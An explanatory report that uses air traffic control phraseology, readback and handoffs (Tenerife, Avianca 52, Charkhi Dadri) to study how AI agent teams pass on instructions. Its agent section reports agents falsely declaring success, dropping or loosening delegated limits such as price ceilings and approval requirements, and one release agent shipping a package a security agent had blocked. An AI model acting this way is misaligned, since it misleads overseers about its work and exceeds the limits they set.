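# Readback, standard phraseology and structured handoffs from aviation and medicine as templates for AI agents

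## How a message can arrive and still be misunderstood

Standard phraseology, readback and structured handoffs are procedures for preventing misunderstandings when people pass on instructions or unfinished work. Standard phraseology is a fixed set of words and phrases for routine instructions, each with one agreed meaning. In a readback, the receiver repeats an instruction, or its critical parts, so that the sender can catch mistakes. A structured handoff puts the facts about unfinished work in a set order, which makes omissions easier to notice. Air traffic control and hospitals adopted these procedures after misunderstandings had killed people. The most notorious case in aviation was the collision of two airliners on a runway at Tenerife in 1977. Teams of AI agents now pass instructions and half-finished jobs to one another in ordinary language, and some of their failures resemble those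 in air traffic control and hospitals.

An agent is a program in which a language model (software that has learned from a very large body of text how to produce more of it) reads messages, decides what to do and acts through tools such as a web browser or a payment system. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loop in which the model plans a step, the software around it carries the step out, and the result returns to the model for use in planning the next step. A message is any text that one party sends for another to act on. The model works only from its context window, the limited text it can take in at one time, which holds its standing instructions, recent messages and the results of its tools. Text that has dropped out of the window no longer affects what the agent does. A handoff is the transfer of unfinished work,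 with the information and responsibility that go with it. Between agents, this often means that one agent writes a summary and another starts from that summary alone.

### Three ways for an instruction to fail

Suppose a purchasing agent writes to an accounts agent, "Please clear the flagged invoices before Friday." In the purchasing agent's message, "clear" means to investigate each invoice and settle whatever raised the flag. The accounts agent instead removes the flags, the payment system pays all fourteen invoices overnight, and the accounts agent replies that it has cleared them. The message arrived intact, but the accounts agent misinterpreted it. The reply is true if "clear" means "remove the flags", and it gives the purchasing agent no reason to check the invoices again.

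This is an interpretation error, in which the words arrive intact but the receiver takes them to mean something else. In a reception error, the words that arrive differ from the words sent. For example, if the list of invoices had broken off after the tenth, the accounts agent might have done the correct task on an incomplete list.

A receiver can also understand an instruction but lose or weaken it when handing over the work. Suppose the message had added that any invoice over $10,000 must wait for the finance manager. The accounts agent could have understood this, processed half the invoices, and passed the rest to a third agent with a note that omitted the limit or changed "must wait" to "check with finance if possible".

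A remedy for one of these failures may not fix another. If the accounts agent had repeated the message word for word, that would have exposed a truncated list but not the misreading of "clear", and it would not have helped when the work changed hands. A reply such as "I will remove the flags so that payment can go ahead" would have exposed the misreading before any money moved.

### What counts as enough evidence of understanding

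*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes how people deal with this problem in conversation. A speaker presents an utterance, and the listener accepts it by giving some evidence of having understood. Both phases are needed to make a contribution to the conversation. Grounding is the process by which the speaker and listener come to believe, mutually, that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes.

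During the acceptance phase, the listener may be in any of four states: unaware that the speaker said anything, aware of it but not hearing it correctly, hearing it correctly but not understanding it, or understanding what the speaker meant. A reception error keeps the listener from hearing correctly, while an interpretation error occurs when the listener hears correctly but misunderstands the meaning. Clark and Brennan illustrate an interpretation error with the Marx Brothers: Groucho says "I want you to meet Mr. Jones", and Chico asks where he should meet him.

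Clark and Brennan argue that people ordinarily look for positive evidence that they have been understood, even though it would take less effort to assume that silence means success. The most common forms are an acknowledgment ("uh huh"), continued attention, and a next turn that makes sense as a response. Chico's question shows Groucho exactly what went wrong, which an "okay" would have hidden.

How much evidence people need that a message was understood depends on their purpose. The gist is enough for gossip, but people want the exact words for telephone numbers, names and addresses, and they use special techniques to get them. In calls to British directory enquiries, for example, callers repeated back the number the operator gave them more than 70 percent of the time. The two parties may also want different amounts of evidence. A father teaching a five-year-old to work a machine may keep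 testing the child long after the child feels sure.

The medium also affects how people show understanding, because they try to keep their joint effort low and use whatever evidence is easy to give. A nod takes almost no effort face to face. By email, the same acknowledgment takes a separate message, although the reader can reread the text and the writer can revise it before sending. Messages between agents resemble email in these respects. The sender sees no nod or puzzled look, so it has to ask in text if it wants evidence of understanding. The model of grounding explains how an instruction enters common ground when both parties accept it, but it helps less when one of them later loses the instruction.

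Agents do not reliably establish a shared understanding of a plan, even when each is capable of the task. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) tested pairs of agents that drew on a shared pool of resources to complete private projects. The two exchanged up to five messages each, then submitted their purchases simultaneously. If their combined requests exceeded the supply of any resource, both scored zero. Every model could solve every scenario alone when given full information. Where the agents' goals were fully compatible, talking raised the share of rounds with the best joint result from 39.7 to 70.2 percent, which still left about three rounds in ten short of it. Where goals conflicted most, the share rose from 7.5 to 33.0 percent. The models were Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, so the size of the gap may not hold for the strongest models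 of late 2026.

### The scale of the problem in aviation

The best early figures for people come from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots and controllers in the United States have voluntarily reported unsafe events since 1976. NASA runs the system. *Information Transfer Problems in the Aviation System* (Billings and Cheaney, 1981) covers 12,373 consecutive reports from May 1978 to July 1980. Experienced aviation professionals reviewed each report and judged whether a failure to pass on information had contributed to the event and, if so, who should have sent the message, by what medium, and what went wrong with it. They found at least one such failure in about 73 percent of the reports. The reviewers sorted the 10,815 failures as follows.

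| What went wrong | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody sent the message | 4,039 | 37% |
| The message was inaccurate, incomplete, ambiguous or garbled | 3,959 | 37% |
| The message was correct but came at the wrong time | 1,356 | 13% |
| The receiver missed or misunderstood it | 1,165 | 11% |
| Equipment failed | 296 | 3% |

The 73 percent is a share of reported problems and does not measure how often ordinary radio calls go wrong. It also depends on the analysts' judgment, as Billings and Cheaney point out. The breakdown is more informative. Radios and other equipment were rarely at fault. The two largest groups were defective messages and messages that nobody sent, and a readback cannot catch an unsent message because there is nothing to read back.

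The table counts missed and misunderstood messages together, so it does not show how many were misunderstood. A study by Grayson and Billings of 6,527 reports to the same system gives a rough idea. According to Cushing (1995), they classed 529 incidents as "ambiguous phraseology", or about one for every twelve reports.

Expectation played a large part in the misunderstandings. A pilot who expects the usual clearance can hear it when the controller has given a different one, and read back the usual one. The controller, who expects to hear the right clearance, may then miss the error. Billings and Cheaney observe that everyone is then working from a wrong assumption, which the readback seems to confirm.

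The same volume has evidence on instructions that people understood and then forgot. Ralph Grayson examined 52 cases in which one controller took over a position from another and the briefing went wrong. Five cases had no briefing, 21 briefings left something out and 26 contained something inaccurate. Forgetting was the most common factor, occurring in 14 cases. One controller had given an aircraft a new heading and forgotten about it by the time a colleague took over. When the pilot called, the colleague assumed this was a first contact. Moments later the aircraft showed up on radar about a mile behind another.

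### The scale of the problem among agents

The reference taxonomy of failures for AI agents comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Six expert annotators read 150 traces, the full records of what a team of agents wrote and did, and identified 14 kinds of failure. The annotators agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A language model then applied the categories to 1,642 traces from seven software frameworks. Of the failures it labelled, 44.2 percent concerned system design, 32.3 percent concerned "inter-agent misalignment" and 23.5 percent concerned checking results.

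The 32.3 percent category covers more than communication, though people often take it as the share of failures due to communication. Its largest item, at 13.2 percent of all failures, is an agent whose action does not match its own stated reasoning, which need not involve a message. Failing to ask for clarification made up 6.8 percent, ignoring another agent's input 1.9 percent and withholding information 0.85 percent. Counting only these three, communication accounts for about a tenth of the failures. Both figures are now dated, since the teams ran on models of the GPT-4o generation.

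Later work describes newer models but does not update that share. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (December 2025) worked with IBM Research to apply the taxonomy to agents diagnosing faults in computer systems. Runs with Gemini-3-Flash showed an average of 2.6 kinds of failure, compared with 5.3 for the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. In the GPT-OSS-120B runs, one small mismatch tended to lead to others. Agents that wrongly declared success were a problem almost everywhere.

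The fullest update is *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026), which studied more than 2,500 runs with models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents worked for different people or organisations, and each held files and permissions that the others could not see. Several of the 20 kinds of failure it identified match those in the invoice example. Some agents asked a colleague to analyse documents that only the requester held, and some colleagues made assumptions about the contents without saying so. When delegating work, agents frequently dropped, narrowed or widened the limits that came with it, such as price ceilings and approval requirements. In one case a security agent marked a malicious software package as blocked, and the release agent shipped it anyway. The study makes claims about which failures occur, not how often, so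 it cannot update the 32.3 percent.

No agent in any of the runs went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim unless the surrounding system forced it to.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 3,211 failed debates, in which several agents discussed a question over more than one round. In 94.9 percent of them, the agents failed to recover from an error or take up a correction. A comparison found failures to recover in 94 percent of failed debates and 37 percent of successful ones. Mistakes were common in successful debates too, with at least one in 91.2 percent of a sample of 500. The agents ran on open-weight models, some of them small, and a debate differs from an instruction, but the finding is a reason to care about confirmation and correction at least as much as wording.

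### Where agents differ from pilots and nurses

Much of the purpose of readback in aviation was to catch mishearing caused by static, unfamiliar accents or similar-sounding call signs. AI agents that exchange text don't have these problems, but their messages can still arrive damaged. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately cut, delayed, lost or corrupted messages in a study of more than 29,000 runs. A shortened message often still looked valid, and the receiving agent carried on. Among the failures with complete records, 20.7 percent gave no immediate sign of trouble; where part of the content was missing, the figure was 76.2 percent. These figures describe what happens after a fault, not how common faults are. Changing the model rescued at most 4.5 percent of the failed cases, while changing the layout of the team rescued between 19.3 and 27.0 percent,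 mainly by giving later agents another route to the missing evidence.

Agents may also share training data, or be copies of one model. Two copies would probably read "clear" the same way more often than two unrelated agents would. But they may also make the same mistake, and then a confirmation from one to the other is worth little. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) calls this danger "monoculture collapse". In the debates of Pitre and colleagues, which fit this pattern, teams built on one model had fewer communication failures than mixed teams but more failures to recover. Part of the resource game fits it too. When goals conflicted most, a pair made up of Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 mini obtained 79.8 percent of the best possible joint reward, while two copies of Claude 4.5 Sonnet obtained 63.7 percent and two copies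 of GPT-5 mini obtained 68.2 percent.

An agent often starts work with no memory of what came before. A controller taking over a position has years of practice and some recollection of the shift, while a new agent relies on whatever text is in its context window. This is why researchers studying agent handoffs look closely at what that text omits. Yao and colleagues tested the effect of memory loss by wiping one partner's context after each round. The share of rounds with the best joint result fell by 7.7 percentage points for Qwen 3.5 Flash and 6.3 for GPT-5 mini, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet did not benefit from a shared history. Memory could also hurt performance. When goals were fully compatible, Qwen pairs that remembered a mediocre allocation repeated it in 31 of 51 cases where they could have improved on it, compared with 5 of 24 when one partner started afresh. The second sample is small,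 but the difference suggests that an agent without the history can sometimes drop a bad plan that the original pair would have kept.

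## How air traffic control words its instructions

A controller and a dozen pilots may share one radio frequency, and often they cannot see one another. Most of what they need to say is routine, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, publishes the words to use for it. The phrases appear in *Air Traffic Management* (2016, amended up to November 2024), ICAO's volume of procedures. ICAO's *Manual of Radiotelephony* (2007) gives worked examples.

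### How the phrases are built

Most phrases are templates, with fixed words and gaps for the details. To send an aircraft higher, a controller says "climb to" and a level. Variants such as "when ready climb to", "stop climb at" and "expedite climb until passing" cover common complications. The pilot therefore knows in advance what kind of item will fill each gap.

The fixed words have listed meanings, which are often narrower than their meanings in everyday English.

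| Word | What it means on the radio |
|---|---|
| CLEARED | Authorised to proceed under the conditions specified |
| ROGER | I have received all of your last transmission |
| WILCO | I understand your message and will comply with it |
| AFFIRM | Yes |
| STANDBY | Wait and I will call you |
| UNABLE | I cannot comply |

In conversation, "okay" can have any of the meanings in the second, third and fourth rows, and the listener has to guess which. ICAO defines a separate term for each. A pilot may never answer "roger" to a yes-or-no question, because it would show only that the pilot had received the question. "Standby" neither approves nor refuses a request. Where a mistake could put an aircraft on an occupied runway, even "wilco" is not specific enough, and under ICAO's procedures a pilot told to hold position must answer "holding". "Cleared" always gives permission, so it could not have had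 two meanings the way "clear" did for the purchasing and accounts agents.

ICAO's standard phraseology does not quite give each word a single meaning. "Negative" can mean "no", "permission not granted", "that is not correct" or "not capable", and the pilot has to work out which from what came before. "Maintain" tells a pilot to stay at a level, but ICAO's procedures include a note that controllers must not use it in place of "climb" or "descend", presumably because some had. ICAO has also withdrawn "go ahead" as an invitation to speak, which a pilot waiting beside a runway could take as an instruction to move forward.

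Pilots and controllers say most numbers digit by digit, so heading 080 is "zero eight zero" and flight level 200 is "two zero zero". They change the pronunciation of several digits, including three ("tree"), five ("fife") and nine ("niner"), so that listeners can tell them apart through static. Altitudes in whole hundreds and thousands are an exception. A pilot at 3,400 feet says "three thousand four hundred", but the number of thousands is still spoken digit by digit, so 12,000 is "one two thousand". Under the UK CAA's *SERA.14035 Transmission of numbers in radiotelephony*, if a listener seems unsure of such a number, the speaker says each digit separately. Speakers replace letters that might be misheard with words, from Alpha to Zulu.

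Each message also names the aircraft it is for. Pilots give the full call sign on first contact and may shorten it only after the controller has done so. Call signs made of an airline's name and a flight number, such as the manual's fictional Fastair 345, have no short form. When aircraft on the same frequency have similar call signs, the wrong crew may act on an instruction. *Chapter 2. General Control*, from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), tells controllers to stress the digits that differ, repeat the airline's name after the flight number and warn each pilot concerned. ICAO also lets controllers temporarily change an aircraft's call sign.

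The order of the parts matters most when an instruction depends on a condition. A controller who wants an aircraft to enter the runway after another has landed gives the call sign, the condition, the clearance and then the condition again. ICAO's example is "SAS 941, behind DC9 on short final, line up behind". A pilot who missed the first mention of the condition would still hear "behind" after "line up". Controllers may use this form on an active runway only if both they and the pilot can see the other aircraft.

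A controller who changes any part of a level clearance must restate all of it, so that the pilot does not have to combine an old message with a new one. Anyone who relays a clearance to an aircraft for a controller must use the exact words received, because a paraphrase might omit a limit that the person relaying it thought unimportant.

### One clearance, phrase by phrase

Before a flight, the crew needs a route clearance, which sets out where the aircraft may go and how high. ICAO fixes the order of its contents: the aircraft, the clearance limit (how far the permission extends), the route, the level, and then any other instructions. The following example, from the radiotelephony manual, uses imaginary places.

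| Phrase | Place in the fixed order | What it tells the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Fastair 345 | Aircraft | This message is for you and nobody else |
| cleared to Kennington | Clearance limit | You have permission to go as far as Kennington |
| via A1 | Route | Follow the airway, or air corridor, called Alpha One |
| FL 280 | Level | Fly at flight level 280, about 28,000 feet on a standard pressure setting |
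| Wicken 3 Delta departure | Other instructions | Leave the airport by the published route of that name |
| squawk 5501 | Other instructions | Set this code on the transponder, which identifies you on radar |

The whole message takes a few seconds to say because much of its content is on a chart. The name of the departure stands for a charted path with its own turns, levels and speeds, so both parties need the same current chart. The fixed order lets the pilot write down each item as it comes and notice if one is missing. If the controller went straight from the route to the transponder code, the pilot would easily see that the level had been left out.

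The pilot then reads back the route clearance. Even a perfect readback does not permit the crew to enter an active runway or take off. The crew needs separate instructions for those steps, first "line up and wait" and then "cleared for take-off" with the runway number. Controllers should give the route clearance before the engines start if they can, and never while the pilot is lining up or taking off.

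When no standard phrase fits, as with a sick passenger, an odd vibration or a lost pilot, pilots and controllers use plain language, which ICAO wants to be as clear and concise as the phrases. According to ICAO, the success of the phrases had led some users to expect that they would be enough for every purpose. In situations the phrases don't cover, the manual advises speaking slowly, avoiding idioms and slang, and using direct statements rather than hints.

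Emergency calls mix fixed and free wording. A pilot says "Mayday", preferably three times, to declare distress, which means serious or imminent danger that requires immediate help. "Pan pan" is for a safety problem that does not need immediate help. After the opening word, the pilot gives as many facts as possible from a set list, including the nature of the trouble, the pilot's intention and the aircraft's position. The pilot may need plain language for these facts, but everyone on the frequency already knows from the opening word how serious the matter is. Distress messages take priority over everything else, and the controller can order other aircraft to stop transmitting.

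### Tenerife and the word "take-off"

On 27 March 1977, a bomb at Las Palmas airport in the Canary Islands diverted traffic to Los Rodeos on neighbouring Tenerife. Parked aircraft blocked the taxiway, so controllers sent two Boeing 747s along the runway. The first, a KLM aircraft, went to the far end and turned round to take off. The second, a Pan American aircraft, followed and was to leave by an exit on the left. Low cloud hid both from the tower, and the airport had no ground radar, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The KLM aircraft began its take-off without permission and struck the other, killing 583 people.

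The transcript in the FAA's *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121* shows how the wording went wrong. Once the aircraft was lined up, the KLM copilot told the tower in one message that the flight was ready for take-off and was waiting for its route clearance. The controller replied with the route clearance, which began "you are cleared", was addressed to the wrong flight number, and included a right turn "after takeoff". The copilot repeated the route and added, "we're now at takeoff".

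The controller apparently took this to mean that the aircraft was in position and waiting. The controller answered "Okay" and, about two seconds later, added "Stand by for takeoff ... I will call you." The Pan American crew was also uneasy and spoke at the same moment to warn that it was still on the runway. Simultaneous transmissions on a shared frequency interfere, so the KLM cockpit heard a shrill noise over both messages for three or four seconds.

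The *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978), from Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation, identifies four acts by the KLM captain as the fundamental cause. He took off without clearance, did not obey the instruction to stand by, did not stop on hearing that the Pan American plane was still on the runway, and assured the flight engineer that it had left. The report lists "inadequate language" as a contributing factor, along with simultaneous transmissions, the weather, congestion and the captain's worry about strict Dutch limits on duty hours.

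The captain released the brakes about a second and a half after the copilot began the readback, before the copilot said "at take-off", so the timing does not support the many accounts that treat the phrase as the cause of the accident. The controller's "okay" did not start the take-off either, because it came some six and a half seconds after the take-off began. The phrase mattered because it failed to alert anyone else. The impact came about 29 seconds after the "okay", and an unmistakable "we are taking off" might have led the tower to order a stop.

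Better English would probably not have helped anyone notice the problem. When Spanish, American and Dutch investigators first listened to the tower recording together, hardly any of them understood that the aircraft was taking off. The linguist Steven Cushing later suggested that the copilot had carried over into English a Dutch construction for an action in progress. This plausibly explains the phrase, but the Spanish conclusions do not include it.

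The interference made the messages harder to hear, but the investigators judged that the tower's instruction to stand by was still intelligible. The Pan American crew did pass its assigned exit. The Dutch government stressed this early on, when, according to Smithsonian Magazine, each country tended to shift blame away from itself. Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation considered the missed exit "not very relevant", because the crew had twice reported that it was still taxiing on the runway. The wording of the exit instruction was also ambiguous. The controller had asked for the "third" exit and, when the crew checked, counted "one, two, three". Both sides agreed on the number but did not settle whether it meant the taxiway marked C-3 or C-4.

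The Spanish board recommended exact compliance with clearances and the use of standard, unequivocal language. It also recommended keeping the word "take-off" out of route clearances and leaving a clear interval between the route clearance and the take-off clearance. These last two measures address confusion between the two clearances. The captain decided to take off when he heard the route clearance. The board's list of causes leaves open whether the crew mistook it for permission to take off, but the FAA concludes that they did.

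ICAO's manual now follows the recommendation. Controllers and pilots say "take off" only when a controller gives a take-off clearance or cancels one. Otherwise they say "departure" or "airborne". Even "prior to take-off" and "after take-off" are wrong, according to SKYbrary's *ICAO Phraseology Reference Guide*. Under these rules, the KLM copilot would have reported "ready", and the turn would have been described as "after departure". To stop an aircraft that is already rolling, the controller uses a separate phrase, "stop immediately", and repeats the call sign.

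The restriction makes "take-off" rare so that people notice it. A pilot who hears the word in any form knows the message is about permission to use the runway at that moment. The restriction cannot stop a crew that starts its take-off without permission, as the KLM captain did, but it removes one way a crew could wrongly believe it has permission.

### Avianca 52 and the emergency nobody declared

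Avianca flight 52, a Boeing 707 flying from Colombia to New York, ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island on 25 January 1990, killing 73 of the 158 people aboard. A phrase in use at Tenerife was ambiguous, but the Avianca crew left out the words that would have declared an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its report on the Avianca crash in 1991.

Bad weather had backed up arrivals, and controllers kept the flight circling for a total of about an hour and a quarter. About 50 minutes before the crash, the first officer learned of a further delay and told the controller that they needed "priority". When asked how long they could wait, the first officer said about five minutes and added that they could no longer reach Boston, their alternate airport. Controllers at the next unit heard about the five minutes but not about Boston. ICAO's rule on exact relaying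 would not have helped, because it covers clearances to aircraft, not pilots' reports.

The first attempt to land failed. The captain told the first officer, in Spanish, to declare an emergency. The first officer told the controller that they would try again and that "we're running out of fuel". The controller, who had not heard an emergency declared, directed the aircraft on a wide turn back towards the airport and asked whether the crew had enough fuel for it. "I guess so," the first officer replied. The engines began to stop a few minutes later.

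Both expressions were accurate, but neither had an agreed meaning that required the controller to act. Every arriving aircraft is using up fuel, and many crews would like to land sooner on a night of long delays. "Priority" could mean a favour or a matter of life and death. The crew may have had reason to think the word was stronger, since the NTSB noted that Boeing's guidance told pilots low on fuel to ask for "priority handling". Either "Mayday" or "emergency" would have removed the doubt. The captain had used "emergency" in the cockpit, but the first officer said neither word on the radio, even after engines had failed.

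The NTSB listed the probable cause as the crew's failure to manage the fuel and to communicate an emergency before the fuel ran out. Contributing factors included the crew's failure to use the airline's dispatchers, the FAA's management of the traffic, and the lack of standard, understandable terms for minimum and emergency fuel. The NTSB's statement of probable cause does not mention national culture, although popular retellings, above all Malcolm Gladwell's *Outliers* (2008), attribute the first officer's mildness to Colombian deference to authority.

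The board asked the FAA to work with ICAO on a common glossary for low fuel. US publications already had the term "minimum fuel", which the crew had not used, but the present two-step scheme entered the international rules only in 2012. A crew first declares "minimum fuel" to tell the controller that the aircraft is committed to one airport and cannot accept further delay. Under ICAO's procedures, the controller gives a standard reply, saying "roger" and stating either that no delay is expected or how long it will be. If the crew then calculates that it will land with less than its final reserve fuel, it declares "mayday fuel". A pilot who is reluctant to declare an emergency therefore has a standard way to warn the controller before that point.

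### Charkhi Dadri and the tests of English

Standard phrases depend on both parties being able to follow the rest of the conversation. On 12 November 1996, a Kazakhstan Airlines Ilyushin descending towards Delhi collided with a Saudi Arabian Airlines Boeing 747 climbing away from the city, killing all 349 people on the two aircraft. They collided above the town of Charkhi Dadri. The controller had assigned the Ilyushin flight level 150 and the Boeing flight level 140, which would have kept them 1,000 feet apart, but the Ilyushin descended below its assigned level.

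An Indian court of inquiry under Justice R. C. Lahoti found that the Ilyushin's unauthorised descent caused the collision. The Kazakh crew's inadequate English, which some summaries treat as the sole cause, was one of several contributing factors and had led the crew to misinterpret the controller's messages. The inquiry also criticised the captain's leadership, the crew's poor coordination and the absence of the standard callouts that crew members use to warn one another of a deviation.

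One common reconstruction is that the crew mistook the Boeing's level, 140, for an instruction. The controller had given that level when warning the crew about the Boeing. Standard traffic information includes the other aircraft's direction, type and level, and the level can sound like an instruction to a listener who follows only the figures. The reconstruction fits the inquiry's finding about English, though nobody can know what the crew thought.

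In 1998 ICAO's Assembly, citing accidents in which poor English had played a part, called for stronger language provisions. ICAO's Council adopted them in 2003. They require pilots on international flights, and the controllers who deal with them, to show that they can speak and understand the language they use on the radio. An examiner scores six skills (pronunciation, structure, vocabulary, fluency, comprehension and interaction) from 1 to 6, and the lowest score is the overall result. Pilots and controllers need at least level 4 to work, and those at level 4 must be retested every three years. The deadline was March 2008, but many countries were not ready, so ICAO gave countries until 2011 if they had a plan to comply.

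The new provisions filled a gap in how people thought about phraseology. ICAO explains that speakers should use the standard phrases whenever they apply, but also need enough plain language for everything else. Someone who has only memorised the phrases can sound fluent until something happens that they don't have the words to describe.

### How closely people keep to the phrases

Air traffic control radio messages follow the prescribed wording less closely than the rulebooks suggest. In *An Analysis of Approach Control/Pilot Voice Communications* (1996), O. Veronika Prinzo of the FAA broke recorded messages into elements, such as an address, a heading or an altitude, and compared each with the prescribed form. Prinzo found an error in 40 percent of the elements.

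"Error" here included leaving out a required word or digit, substituting one word for another, grouping digits that should be separate, adding superfluous words and giving only part of a readback. It also included faults of delivery, such as slurring, stammering and filling a pause with "er". Many of these errors would cause no trouble. Saying "twenty-four" instead of "two four" counts the same as omitting the runway number, although only the omission is likely to send an aircraft to the wrong place. The 40 percent figure therefore measures departures from the standard in everyday speech, not misunderstandings.

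Both native and non-native English speakers can make radio communication harder. Tiewtrakul and Fletcher (2010) studied recordings from Bangkok, where the controllers were Thai, and found more communication errors with pilots whose first language was not English. Accents and unfamiliar vocabulary are obstacles, but native speakers also create difficulties because they can speak fast, shorten phrases and use idioms without noticing. ICAO sets a ceiling of 100 words a minute, with a slower pace when the listener has to write, and discourages even courtesies. An English test that identifies pilots who cannot follow plain speech is not designed to identify fluent controllers who speak too quickly for a foreign crew.

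The meaning of standard phrases can also drift, even among professionals who train on the same documents. Published departure and arrival routes, such as the Wicken 3 Delta departure in the example above, let a controller convey a long list of levels and speeds by giving a name. *Clearances for Departing and Arriving Aircraft* describes how practice diverged until controllers and crews attached different meanings to the same terms. In 2016 ICAO replaced the local variants with explicit wording. "Climb via SID to" a level (a SID is a standard instrument departure) keeps the published restrictions in force, while "climb unrestricted to" removes them. These phrases are longer than the ones they replaced, which makes it tempting to shorten them, but ICAO warns in *The Provisions* that doing so can lead to readback errors and unsafe deviations.

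### Why the benefit is hard to measure

There is little before-and-after evidence that standard phraseology prevents accidents. ICAO states in its manual that non-standard wording has contributed to accidents and incidents, but does not estimate how many the standard wording prevents. Fatal collisions are so rare that one country's record over several years could not show the effect of changing a phrase. The rules also apply worldwide, so there is no comparable group of airports working without them.

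Other safety measures were introduced at the same time as the language changes. After Charkhi Dadri, India required collision-avoidance equipment on aircraft, and Delhi separated its arriving and departing traffic. Both measures would reduce collisions even if pilots' English did not improve. Better radar and changes in crew training also make it hard to isolate the effect of standard phraseology after Tenerife.

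Accident reports also cover only the flights that went wrong. Investigators can show that "at take-off" misled the tower, but they don't know on how many flights a crew used equally loose wording without incident. Prinzo's figure implies that there are a great many. Recordings of ordinary traffic could supply that count, but they contain too few accidents to link wording to crashes. The case for standard phrases therefore rests mainly on evidence of how the misunderstandings happened. The records of Tenerife and Avianca 52 show which words failed, who misunderstood them, and what a fixed phrase would have told the listener.

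## How pilots and controllers confirm instructions

Standard phraseology narrows what an instruction can mean, but the controller still needs to know whether the right crew heard it correctly. Closed-loop communication provides this check. The controller gives an instruction, the crew reads it back, and the controller confirms or corrects the readback.

### The loop step by step

Suppose a controller tells Fastair 345 to descend to flight level 80. The pilot replies, "Descending to flight level 180, Fastair 345." The controller compares this readback with the instruction, a step called hearback, and notices the wrong level. Under ICAO's procedures, the controller then says "negative" and gives the correct level. The pilot reads that back, and the exchange ends once the controller has heard the right level from the right aircraft.

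Cardosi, Falzarano and Han (1998) point out in *Pilot-Controller Communication Errors* that readback lets controllers check what the pilot heard and gives them a second chance to notice their own mistakes. For example, a controller who meant to say flight level 90 but said 80 might realise it on hearing "80" read back.

After a correct readback, the controller often says nothing. The pilot takes the silence as confirmation, though it could also mean that the controller was busy. This makes it dangerous for a pilot who is unsure of an instruction to read back a best guess and trust the controller to object if it is wrong. *Human Factors in Aviation Operations* (Monan, 1988), a study of 417 incident reports, warned pilots against this. Cardosi and colleagues give the same warning and tell pilots to ask instead.

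ICAO requires pilots to read back the safety-related parts of any spoken clearance or instruction. They must always read back:

- route clearances
- any clearance or instruction to enter, land on, take off from, hold short of, cross, taxi on or backtrack along a runway
- the runway in use, altimeter settings and transponder codes
- levels, headings and speeds
- transition levels, where descending crews switch their altimeters from the standard pressure setting to the local one

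For other instructions, pilots may read back the message or clearly acknowledge that they understand and will comply, so "wilco" can be enough. Most of the items on the list are numbers or runways. A wrong number usually sounds as plausible as the right one, so a crew can act on it without noticing the error.

"Roger" is not enough for these items, because a pilot who heard 180 instead of 80 could still say it in good faith. Adding the number helps only if the pilot also says what it refers to. "Roger, 250" could mean a heading, a level or a speed, while "climbing to 250" can only mean a level.

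A controller working a sector with more than 17 aircraft told a crew to turn left to heading 270, and the pilot answered, "OK, leaving 310 for 270." The controller took this to mean that the aircraft was turning from heading 310 to heading 270. It was actually descending from flight level 310 to flight level 270, and it came too close to other traffic. The pilot said neither "heading" nor "descending", so the controller could not tell from the readback that the pilot had misunderstood.

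Practice has been looser in the United States, where researchers took most of the measurements below. The FAA recommends that pilots read back altitudes, headings and runway assignments, but requires controllers to obtain a readback of any instruction to hold short of a runway. *An Analysis of Tower (Ground) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Bürki-Cohen, 1995) urged pilots to read back hold-short instructions and frequency changes even when they felt certain of them.

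Most pilots read back hold-short instructions. Chen, Kopald and colleagues (2017) examined 220 of these instructions in *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition*, while developing software that checks readbacks. Pilots repeated 199 in full and 12 in part. In the other nine cases, the reply mentioned neither the runway nor the need to hold short, and the controller asked for the missing readback in five of them.

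### Where the loop breaks

Cardosi and colleagues analysed 386 reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System from 1991 to 1996, leaving out equipment faults. The reports described 407 communication errors.

| What happened | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The pilot read back the instruction wrongly and the controller did not correct it | 47% |
| The pilot did not read back the instruction | 25% |
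| The pilot correctly read back an instruction that the controller had not intended | 18% |
| Other errors, such as a pilot misunderstanding a clearance | 10% |

These shares, too, cover only reported problems. A controller who catches a wrong readback has usually prevented the problem, so nobody files a report. The data also depend on the memory of people who had just misheard or misspoken.

Controllers miss wrong readbacks partly because they rarely hear one, which reinforces their expectation that the next will be correct. More than 99 percent of the readbacks in the recordings that Cardosi and colleagues cite were correct. Controllers are also planning their next instruction while they listen. One controller missed a readback while briefing a replacement and taking information from a supervisor. Catching one error can also make a controller miss another. A controller told a crew to climb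 to 10,000 feet and to turn after passing 3,000. The pilot got both altitudes wrong, and the controller corrected the altitude for the turn but not the one for the climb.

Call signs cause many of these errors. Similar call signs contributed to 54 percent of the 68 cases in which a crew accepted an instruction meant for another aircraft. In such cases, the readback may be correct except for the call sign at the end, the part a controller is least likely to check. Cardosi and colleagues suggest that crews with similar call signs say their call sign both before and after the readback.

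When a pilot does not read back an instruction, the controller cannot check whether the pilot heard it correctly. In one case, a first officer over the Caribbean asked to fly directly to a navigation beacon. The controller answered "unable", the captain heard "when able", and the first officer acknowledged with only the flight number. In 29 percent of the errors without a readback, the pilots had heard what they expected to hear. Many were so sure of what they had heard that they saw no need to confirm it. However, in 8 percent of cases the frequency was too crowded for a timely readback, and in 3 percent the controller had given instructions to several aircraft in a row without leaving a gap for replies.

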